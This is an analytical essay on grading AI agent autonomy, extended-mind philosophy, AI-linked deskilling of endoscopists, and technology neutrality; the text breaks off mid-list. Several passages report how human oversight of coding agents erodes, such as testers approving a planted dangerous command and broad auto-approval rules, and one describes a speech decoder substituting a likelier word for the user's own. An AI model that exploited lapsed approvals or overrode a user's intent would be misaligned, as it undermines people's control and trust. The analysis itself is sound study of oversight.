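The best-known scale for a whole task comes from the engineering body SAE International, which first issued its standard J3016 in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from no driving automation (level 0) to full driving automation (level 5). The levels describe how a person and a system divide the driving while the system is on. Driving here includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to events. It excludes what *J3016* (2016) calls strategic aspects, such as whether, when and where to travel, so someone still chooses the destination even for a level 5 car.

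At level 1, the system either steers or controls speed, as adaptive cruise control does. At level 2, it does both, but the driver must always watch the road and be ready to take over, even without warning, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must take over when prompted. At level 4, it can keep driving safely under those conditions even if nobody responds. At level 5, it can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

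The decisive step is from level 2 to level 3. In a traffic jam, a level 2 car and a level 3 car may move identically, but the level 2 driver must still watch the road because the system isn't doing the whole job. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters too, because a level 3 car still relies on a person who may have stopped paying attention. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that SAE's 2021 revision clarified the difference between levels 3 and 4, including the role of the standby driver.

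Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation* explains that the manufacturer sets the level when it designs the system, and the driver decides when to switch it on. The same car can therefore be at level 3 on a motorway and level 0 on the next street.

### What is left for the user

Driving is a familiar task, so engineers can list its parts and ask whether the driver or the car does each one. An AI agent might do almost any office task, and nobody could make such a list for all of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines five levels by the user's remaining role. Its example is a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. The agent's model and tools stay the same at every level.

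- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's views along the way. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
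- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or has reached an action that requires approval.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Levels 3 and 4 differ subtly, because agents at both levels ask the user questions. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while a level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user only to confirm that choice.

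The most important step on Feng and colleagues' scale seems to be from level 2 to level 3, because a user who can no longer take over has to rely on the agent to raise the right questions, though they don't single out any step as decisive. Level 5 is less extreme than it sounds, because a user who watches the logs and has a working off-switch is on the loop by the OECD's definition rather than out of it.

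Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, so the developer sets the level on this scale. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" to mean only an impetus for action, so that the definition can cover machines. They compare two agents. One has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of calculations without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The other has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy.

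Anyone worried about an agent can therefore change either property. A firm that fears losing customer records could remove the agent's access to the database, or keep the access and require approval for every deletion.

Autonomy and capability are harder to separate in measurement. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tester first let an agent attempt some tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen score, the tester repeats the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it does. The least help the agent needed determines its level. But this partly measures capability, because an incompetent agent would need a lot of help to pass and so would receive a low grade, even if its owner had designed it to run unattended and never checked on it.

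### Scope, control and access

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank interface, sets out a five-level scale to help courts and insurers decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. It grew out of a workshop paper, Soder, Smakman and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy* (2024). An agent's level depends on the range of tasks it can do, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments. Agents at levels 1 and 2 do a few narrow tasks under substantial oversight. A level 5 agent pursues open-ended goals with very broad access, and people have few opportunities to intervene.

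The decisive step on this scale is from level 3 to level 4. Interface expects the user to be clearly "in charge" up to level 3 and to have less control above it, although in the brief's summary responsibility already starts to shift towards developers at level 3. This shift in responsibility is modelled on British law on automated vehicles, which moves liability away from the person in the car once the car drives itself.

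The developer determines most of what the scale measures, but a court or an insurer would assign the level, perhaps after something had gone wrong. They would have little guidance, since Interface acknowledges that measuring these levels is an open research problem. It also acknowledges that cars operate in a more bounded domain than agents. Because the scale combines three properties in one number, a narrow agent that runs unattended and a broad agent under close supervision could both land near the middle, although they need quite different precautions.

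### One coding agent under two settings

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that keeps logging customers out of an online shop. The agent can edit files, run commands and search the web. In one setting, it proposes each action and waits for her approval, and she can edit the code herself at any time. In the other, it works on a separate copy of the code and gives her the finished repair, which goes live only if she accepts it.

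| Scale | Approval of every action | Review of the finished work only |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the human | In the loop throughout | On or out of the loop during the work, in the loop for the release |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1, or 2 if the agent drafts the plan | Level 4 |
| Interface | About level 3 | About level 4 |

Feng and colleagues' level names can mislead here. The programmer who approves every action is not an "approver" in their sense, because that name belongs to level 4, where the agent asks for approval only in exceptional cases. They put agents that wait for approval of every suggestion at level 1, but they expect the user to do the planning at that level. If this agent works out on its own how to find the fault, level 2 is a better fit. If the programmer reviews the work only at the end, the agent is at level 4. It would reach level 5 if the repair went live automatically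 and she could do nothing except switch the agent off.

On interface's scale, the agent is too versatile for levels 1 and 2 under either setting. It fits level 3 while the programmer controls how it does the work, and level 4 once she doesn't. The grade rises by only one level because the agent's range of tasks and access to outside tools haven't changed, but at level 4 the user is no longer clearly in charge. If she blocked only its web access, its grade might fall on interface's scale but would stay the same on Feng and colleagues' scale.

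The model is identical under both settings, so calling the model itself "level 4" would be a mistake.

### Autonomy in use

Anthropic has measured how much autonomy people give its coding agent, Claude Code. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints the study from February 2026, when Claude Code still required approval of each action by default. The median turn, or stretch of work before the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

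This growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic inferred that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. That is plausible, but running time is a rough measure of autonomy. A slow model takes longer than a fast one to do the same work, and an agent may spend half an hour waiting for a test to finish.

The changes in how people supervised the agent are more informative. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5%. Both rates can rise together because people who let the agent run have to step in to stop it, while those who approve each action have little need to interrupt. The experienced users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Some of the difference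 may be due to selection, since people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it for 750 sessions.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would start by default in a mode where an automated classifier, instead of the user, checks each action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. For a user who had been approving every action and kept the new default, this was roughly a move from level 1 or 2 to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and it required no change to the model.

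People sometimes cite *time horizons*, estimated by the AI evaluation organisation METR, as measures of autonomy. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In a passage quoted by Ftrain, Anthropic contrasts METR's estimate of nearly five hours for one model, which later models have exceeded, with turns in Claude Code, which almost always last well under an hour. Anthropic cautions that the figures are not directly comparable. The five hours measure a task's difficulty for a person, and the model may finish it much faster. METR also tests models in an idealised setting, with no human interaction or real-world consequences, while in ordinary use the agent stops to ask questions and people interrupt it.

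A time horizon therefore measures capability. A model with a five-hour horizon has very little autonomy if its user must approve every command. A garden sprinkler on a timer can run unattended all summer, yet its horizon would be close to zero.

### When the grade is wrong

Manufacturers and developers choose a level of autonomy when they design a system, but people may use it at a different one. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed, although someone reading the documentation before Anthropic changed the default would have concluded that a human approved every action. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

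A grade based on a machine's tools and permissions can also overstate how far it acts on its own. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted access to the command line on their own virtual machines. The agents could act unprompted through a check-in every 30 minutes and a system for scheduling tasks, but they rarely used either to pursue a goal by themselves. They kept asking people for detailed instructions, and one did so even after being told to act autonomously. Software faults may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after fixing them.

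Shapira and colleagues place these agents at level 2 of a six-level scale by the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky. To reach level 3, an agent must recognise when a task is beyond it and hand the task to a person. The low grade therefore reflects a missing ability and does not mean that the agents were closely supervised. Level 2 means something different for Feng and colleagues, and a reader who confused the two would badly misjudge these agents, which could run any command.

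Even someone who approves each action may not be reading what she approves. Anthropic found that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The 97% acceptance rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

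Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so programmers with something to lose might do better. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people tire of approving things. Once a person stops reading the requests, a system that nominally has a human in the loop is close to one that doesn't. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that can do something dangerous after a single easy approval is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

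Scales based on the user's role also leave out people other than the user. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who dealt with AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors could reject a system's suggestions and made the final decisions. The bankers had to tell customers about an automated system's loan decisions and explain them. In management, software assigned shifts to some of the workers. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are, but they do show that the person dealing with a system may not be the one who chose its level of autonomy.

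Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. If a manager asks scheduling software for next week's rota and approves it before it goes out, the software has a human in the loop. But an employee who finds out on Friday that she is working on Sunday had no part in that approval, and a loan applicant likewise has no say over the system that rejects him. A regulator should ask whose involvement a grade measures before relying on it.

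## Deciding whether a device has become part of a person

The scales of autonomy divide work between a person and a machine, so they assume that the two can be told apart. A phone that its owner consults before every appointment isn't physically joined to the body, but that doesn't settle whether it is part of the person. Philosophers have therefore asked what a device contributes to a person's thinking and what happens when it is gone.

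### Therapy, enhancement and extension

*Therapy* restores a capacity that illness or injury has reduced, or makes up for its loss. *Enhancement*, when contrasted with therapy, raises a capacity above the normal level. *Extension* means that something outside the brain does part of a person's thinking. Extension can serve either therapy or enhancement, because it is defined by where the thinking happens rather than by how well the person ends up doing.

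| | Brings someone towards the normal level | Takes someone beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| All the thinking stays in the brain | A drug that helps a boy with ADHD to concentrate | The same drug, if it sharpens the concentration of a student without ADHD |
| Some of the thinking happens outside the brain | A notebook that a man with Alzheimer's disease uses as his memory | Pen and paper for a mathematician solving a long equation |

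A drug can enhance a student without extending her. Hernández-Orallo and Vold explain in *AI Extenders* that a drug may change what the brain does, but everything that carries the person's thoughts stays inside the head. A notebook can extend its owner even though it never enters his body.

The same device can be therapy for one user and enhancement for another. Vold and Hernández-Orallo, in *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, imagine Lewis, a ten-year-old with ADHD, whose device monitors his movements, speech and gaze and keeps him on task with a game-like scoring system. He is allowed to use it in exams, and his classmates envy him. If one of them borrowed it and did better than usual, it would enhance her, though it would work the same way for both children. Whether the device extends someone also depends on the user, but in this case what matters is how closely she relies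 on it.

### The parity argument

Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998), the best-known argument that minds can extend into objects, begins with the computer game Tetris, in which the player must fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300. Players often rotate shapes on the screen to work out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does.

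Most people would accept that the player with the implant is thinking when she uses it. But the button and screen do the same job as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that they are outside her skull. Clark and Chalmers conclude that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it. Philosophers call this the *parity principle*.

Their second example concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just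 as her memory guides hers.

A critic could say Otto only believed the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers find this needlessly complicated because Otto uses the notebook for everything, and nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believed the address was in her memory.

They identify four features that make Otto's case convincing:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
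- He can get the information easily.
- He trusts the information automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are unsure about the last feature, because people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. They also require a reliable connection, though not a perfect one. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep, and she still has beliefs then.

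The features come in degrees. A diary that its owner sometimes forgets to check is less clearly part of her memory than Otto's notebook is of his, and Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people. Vold and Hernández-Orallo report that some critics think a fuller description of human memory would exclude the notebook, while others think the conditions would make a whole library part of its reader's mind.

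A user meets the trust condition if she believes everything a chatbot says but not if she checks every answer, so careless use makes the chatbot a better candidate for being part of her mind. This isn't a contradiction, since people also trust their own unreliable memories, but it does mean that calling a device part of someone's mind is not an endorsement. Clark is more hopeful in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He says that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts, and that this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI.

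### Being connected and being a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a basic mistake, the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. They say he shows that an object is closely connected, or coupled, to a thinker, then infers that it is part of the thinker's mind. But the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle without being part of it. Likewise, a pencil doesn't start thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 when a mathematician holds it.

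Adams and Aizawa say that whether something is part of a mind depends on what kind of process goes on inside it. They propose that thinking must involve *non-derived content*, meaning states that represent something without anyone having agreed on what they represent. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because of a convention about letters and numbers. Nobody agreed on what Inga's brain states mean, and nobody could have, because people can't pick out a particular brain state and assign it a meaning.

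Clark replied with the counterexample of someone solving a logic problem, who may picture overlapping circles that stand for overlapping sets. The circles have this meaning by convention, yet picturing them is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains only what circles on paper mean. We would have no mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but it doesn't follow that a convention gives those images their content. This answer seems right and weakens Clark's example, but Adams and Aizawa still need some other account of how brain states get their meaning, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

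Clark also suggests that, at a sufficiently general level, Otto's notebook and Inga's memory may work in the same way, because both store information and make it available. Adams and Aizawa reply that the available evidence is against this. DVD players and digital cameras also process information, but on different principles from the brain, which is why a brain can recognise a face in varied conditions but cannot play a DVD. Adams and Aizawa present this as an empirical claim that future research could overturn, and admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

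Clark's longer reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), maintains that Adams and Aizawa's objections do not undermine the extended mind. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends it against the charge of fallacy and the demand for a mark of the cognitive. Other defenders have given up parity. As Vold and Hernández-Orallo explain, this "second wave" holds that an external aid can be part of a mind because it does something the brain does not do, provided the two are integrated well enough to guide behaviour together. On this view, the differences between brains and notebooks are no objection. But its proponents still have to explain why good integration makes the aid part of the mind rather than just useful to it, so Adams and Aizawa's first complaint still applies.

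People can classify most devices without deciding whether they are part of a person. If a surgeon cuts the nerve to a muscle, the muscle stops working, whether or not the nerve was part of it. A thief who takes Otto's notebook leaves him unable to find the museum, and the harm is much the same whether or not the notebook was part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. That judgement requires showing only that the person depends on those surroundings, which is easier than establishing where their mind ends.

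### Extenders

Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept the extended mind thesis, but their definition of an extender is useful even to people who reject it. It covers any external object or software that is coupled to a person and helps her to think, "such that all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when it is absent. "External" excludes drugs, and "coupled" excludes work that a person hands over completely. The last clause excludes learning, because someone who has learned a method keeps the benefit. "More than" allows for atrophy, in which the person ends up less capable than before she had the device.

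They use A for the person and E for the system, and distinguish four relations between them:

- **A[E]**: E extends A, who carries out the task as an individual with E's help.
- **A + E**: A and E collaborate as two separate parties.
- **A ← E**: E replaces or overrides A.
- **AE**: A has internalised what E does and no longer needs it.

In their example, a woman who knows some German wants to read her German friend's letters in English. If she submits a year's letters to a translation system at once and reads the results, she has outsourced the job. The system does all the translating, and the translations are only as good as the system can make them.

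She might instead work through each letter with the system, deciding which sentences to give it and correcting its mistakes. In one letter, her friend suggests meeting "an der Bank", which could mean at the bank or at the bench. The system translates it as "at the bank", but she knows that her friend always waits on a bench in the park, so she corrects it. Elsewhere the system supplies words she has never seen. The translation is better than either could have produced alone. This is A[E] because she controls the process and combines the results.

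In the third case, she studies the output and notices how the system breaks up long German sentences and moves the verbs forward. After a while she does this herself. To that extent she has internalised the system's method and would keep the skill if the system disappeared.

The software is the same in each case, so the unit of classification has to be the woman and the software together. Hernández-Orallo and Vold add that the second case depends on the software's lack of autonomy. If the software decided by itself which letters to answer and wrote the replies, it and the woman would at most be collaborating, and it might have replaced her.

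Hernández-Orallo and Vold give four reasons for analysing extenders separately from autonomous agents. First, an extender's designers need an accurate model of its user to know which abilities to strengthen or make up for. Second, people with new abilities may behave less predictably. Third, a badly designed or failing extender harms the user's own thinking more directly, by making her mentally lazy or dependent or by letting her skills waste away. Fourth, since the user remains in control, developers may find it easier to pass responsibility to her.

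Some of these reasons separate the two classes less sharply than others. An autonomous assistant also works better with a good model of its user, and a man who always travels in driverless cars will get worse at driving. But he knows that he isn't driving, whereas a translator who uses software every day is still translating and may not notice how much skill she has lost until the software fails.

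### The removal test

The definition suggests an experiment. A tester measures how well someone does a task before she gets the device, while she is using it and after she has lost it. The share of the benefit that disappears is

share lost = (score with device − score after removal) / (score with device − score before)

Suppose the woman translates 60 of 100 test sentences correctly before she gets the software and 85 with it, a benefit of 25. Her score after the software is removed could mean several things.

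| Score after removal | Share of the benefit lost | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | She has internalised the whole benefit |
| 70 | 0.6 | She has learned something but still depends on the software |
| 60 | 1 | The benefit depended entirely on the software |
| 50 | 1.4 | She has also lost some of the skill she started with |

On a literal reading of the definition, the software would not be an extender in the second row, because she has kept some of the benefit. It makes more sense to say that it partly extends her and has partly taught her.

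The test alone can't identify an extender, because a carpenter who loses her hammer or a person whose outsourced translation service closes also loses the whole benefit of having it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold acknowledge that the same is true of drugs. The tester must therefore also check that the device is external and closely coupled to the user. For coupling, Vold and Hernández-Orallo broadly endorse a framework by the philosopher Richard Heersmink. Its criteria, all matters of degree, include how far the user trusts the device, how reliably she can use it and how far it is tailored to her.

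The test also needs a comparison group. Otto's memory will get worse whether or not he owns a notebook. If he loses the notebook after three years and does worse than he did before he had it, his disease alone may explain the decline. Only a comparison with similar patients who never used a notebook could show whether relying on it had made him worse.

### Doctors with and without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, comes close to a removal test. They examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance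 is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on "off" days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to allow the doctors time to get used to the system.

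| Period | AI in use? | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction, "on" days | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |
| After introduction, "off" days | No | 648 | 22.4% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

These figures don't fit the formula, because the doctors did no better with AI than before it arrived, so they had no gain over their original level to lose. The AI looks helpful only in comparison with the "off" days, and even that gap of about three points could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, some of the gain in detection found in earlier randomised trials may have come from a decline in the comparison group.

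However, the study was observational, and other things changed when the centres introduced AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as it would if their first-period rates had been high by chance. The number of *advanced* adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

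Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm it.

Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such people's skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to dismiss other explanations that depend on the passage of time, but it is an equally good argument against a real loss of skill. A drop in attention is more plausible. The doctors may have grown used to a system that pointed things out and looked less carefully on days when it was off. Their attention might recover within weeks if the AI were permanently withdrawn,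 but the study couldn't detect this because the AI kept being switched back on.

Another study found no decline. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% got better even when working without AI, which suggests internalisation in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's terms. Those who started lower neither improved nor declined. The research team included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for caution. The editorial wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, because every doctor in that study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

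The two studies together don't establish whether AI makes doctors worse. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order. Such a trial would need a long period without AI to distinguish lost skill from lapsed attention.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A *brain–computer interface* records activity in a person's brain and turns it into commands for something such as a cursor, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser. It puts software between the person's intention and her action, unlike a cochlear implant, which sends signals inwards. The software's errors can therefore look like things she chose to do.

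Suppose a paralysed woman tries to say "The coffee is bitter". Recordings of brain activity are noisy, so the software combines them with a language model that estimates which words are likely to come next. The recording favours "bitter" over "better" by 3 to 1, but the language model favours "better" by 9 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the combined odds are 9/3, or 3 to 1 in favour of "better", and the synthesiser says that the coffee is better. The language model usually corrects errors in the recording and helps her say what she means, but here it has replaced her word with one that other people use more often.

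In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation, the successful corrections are cases of A[E] and this one is a case of A ← E. They differ in whether the output matches her intention, which she knows. Completions are harder to classify. If she attempts "I would like" and the software adds "to go home", she may not yet have decided how to end the sentence. In that case the software has chosen part of the content, and there is no earlier intention for it to match. If she reads the suggestion and accepts it, she has made it her own, as an employer does when she signs a letter that her secretary drafted. If the synthesiser speaks the suggestion before she can accept it, the software has acted beside her or in her place, and her listeners may still hold her to what it said.

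Software can complete someone's thoughts without an implant, as a phone does when it suggests the next word. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a category for such cases, which mix intention and extension, and uses writing and drawing as examples. It also discusses risks to authenticity and the possibility that people's creative abilities will atrophy.

Clark and Chalmers's doubtful fourth condition is useful here because Otto had consciously accepted everything in his notebook, whereas the woman has never considered the ending the software supplies. If constant presence, easy access and automatic trust were enough, every completion would become part of a sufficiently trusting user's thinking, including those she would have rejected if she had considered them.

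The removal test is of limited help. If doctors switch off the whole interface, the woman can't speak, which shows only that she depends on it. Switching off the language model alone would be more informative. A tester could ask her to say a list of sentences, some unusual, with the language model on and then off. If she makes fewer errors overall with the model on, but the unusual sentences come out as ordinary ones, the model is helping her to speak while limiting what she can say.

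Asking the user whether she was the one who acted may not settle whether a device has become part of her. Psychologists call the feeling of doing something oneself the *sense of agency*. They measure it by asking people to rate how much control they felt, or to judge the time between an action and its effect, which people tend to underestimate when they acted voluntarily. But a user may be unable to tell her own thoughts from the device's output. Clark and Chalmers quote Maureen McHugh's science fiction novel *China Mountain Zhang*, whose narrator discovers that he can query a computer system without being plugged into it. He asks, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?", because having to plug himself in used to give him a sense of which thoughts were his own and which information came from the system.

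His difficulty shows why we can't use the feeling to decide the matter. The woman might feel that she chose an ending the software supplied, because it was the sort of thing she would say. She might also feel no control over a correctly decoded word that came out two seconds late. To test this, an experimenter could sometimes replace the decoded word with the word she had been asked to say, without telling her. If she felt just as much in control of the replacements, her sense of agency would depend on whether the word was right and wouldn't show whether she had produced it.

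## What calling something only a tool settles

People call guns, search engines and chatbots "only tools", usually to make a point about who is to blame. A manufacturer may say the same of a speech synthesiser that produces a word its user never chose. The phrase can mean that a person acted and the device did not, that the device is morally neutral, or that its user could give it up whenever she liked. The first claim can be true when either of the others is false, because a person can do all the acting with a device that is biased or that she can no longer manage without.

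### Means and ends

On the *instrumental view*, technology supplies means to ends that people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links this view to an idealised picture of engineering as a service, in which clients say what they need and engineers work out how best to provide it. In practice, engineers also set many of their own tasks, for instance when they notice something to improve in an existing product. This doesn't contradict the instrumental view, because an engineer who sets herself a task has still chosen an end. The view leaves open whether a device suits some ends better than others.

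The stronger *neutrality thesis* holds that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that only its uses are open to moral judgement. A knife can be used to commit murder or to peel an orange for someone who is starving, and on this view the knife deserves neither blame nor credit. The American National Rifle Association relies on the same idea when it says that people, not guns, kill people. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* points out that the association uses this slogan to oppose gun control.

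Philosophers rarely defend the thesis explicitly. Heyndels names one clear exception, Pitt (2014), whose *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”* argues that the products of technology are dead matter and contain nothing that could bear a value. Pitt challenges critics to show that talk of values "in" a device states a fact and is not just a figure of speech.

Critics usually reply that designers make things for a purpose, so a device serves some goals easily and others badly or not at all. An assault rifle, for example, is well suited to killing people. Pitt could accept this as a description of the rifle's physical properties. Whether we should also call that suitability a "value" seems to be partly a question about words.

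An argument by the philosopher David Morrow, discussed in an article from the think tank IEET, avoids this problem. Morrow says technologies are not always neutral because they change how difficult or expensive people's options are, which can create or worsen collective action problems. Suppose fifty people fish in a lake, and each wants a good catch but also wants the lake to stay full of fish. Someone starts selling a cheap sonar device that makes fish easy to find. Each person uses it to catch more, because holding back alone would not save the lake, and within a few years the fish are gone. The device has led to a result that all fifty wanted to avoid, even though none of them misused it or changed their aims.

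Pitt could still insist that the sonar contains no values and that people caught the fish. But that defense makes his thesis much less useful to anyone who opposes regulation, because the owner of the lake could accept all of it and still ban the sonar. Similarly, "people kill people" may be true about who acts, but we can't infer from it whether fewer people would die if guns were harder to get.

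### Winner's bridges

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that physical objects can embody relations of power. His most famous example was about two hundred low bridges over the parkways on Long Island, near New York City. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s onwards, had them built. According to Winner, Moses wanted to keep poor and black people, who depended on buses, away from places such as Jones Beach, so he made the bridges too low for buses. If that is true, the bridges kept people out for decades without anyone having to turn them away.

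Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found little evidence for this story. Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro relied on conversations with two men. One was Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses and who, according to Caro, had been told by him to build the bridges low. The other was Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who noticed the low bridges while driving, measured one and found that it was only eleven feet high at the kerb. He concluded at once that Moses had wanted to keep buses out. Joerges knew of no earlier source for this motive.

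He also argues that the bridges had little effect on who reached the beaches. Long Island had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads, so people without cars had other ways to get there. Parkways across the United States already barred buses and lorries, because planners intended them for recreational driving. The only exception Joerges mentions is the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Higher bridges would have cost a lot of money, and the only extra vehicles they would have let through were already banned.

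Joerges's point about the rules shows that Koppelman's inference was hasty, since a builder with no prejudices might have built the same bridges. But it doesn't clear Moses. A planner who wanted to exclude buses permanently had a reason to build low despite the ban, because a later government could repeal the ban quickly but would need years to rebuild two hundred bridges. The alternative routes were also limited, since train fares were high and Moses vetoed a branch line to Jones Beach. Shapiro's testimony remains the only direct evidence of what Moses intended, and it was reported by a biographer whose accuracy some historians question.

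Joerges shows how the details of the story changed as scholars repeated it, including in Winner's own retelling. In the second-edition preface to *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway. According to Joerges, that was a separate road that Moses built alongside the parkways to relieve congestion.

The case against neutrality does not depend on Moses's motives. Winner also argued that some technologies fit certain social arrangements better than others, or even require them, and he thought a society could not have nuclear power stations and keep its democratic forms. That claim is contentious too, but the sociologist Bruno Latour gives a more ordinary example. A door with an automatic closer is awkward for small children, very old people and anyone carrying packages, often removal men and delivery workers. Presumably nobody who fitted one intended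 this, but a building manager can discover the unequal effect by watching who struggles with the door.

### Influence without agency

Other critics of neutrality look at how devices affect their users' experience. According to a page from Aberystwyth University, the philosopher Don Ihde argued that tools inevitably select, amplify and reduce aspects of experience. A telescope, for example, enlarges the Moon and cuts out the sky around it. Peter-Paul Verbeek calls technologies "active mediators" that help to shape what people perceive and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* illustrates the idea with search engines, which present information in a particular order. Someone who needs a plumber chooses which one to ring, but the ranking affects which plumbers she considers, and she will probably ring one near the top.

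Calling the search engine "active" might suggest that it is an agent, and Latour's definition would make it one. He held that anything that makes a difference to a system is an agent, and that human and technological agency are therefore symmetrical. This definition is too broad for sorting technologies, since it would include a rock that blocks a pipe. Verbeek agrees with Latour that technology influences what people do, but denies that human and technological agency are fully symmetrical.

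The most careful attempt to separate moral importance from moral agency is by the philosopher Deborah Johnson. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has an internal mental state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
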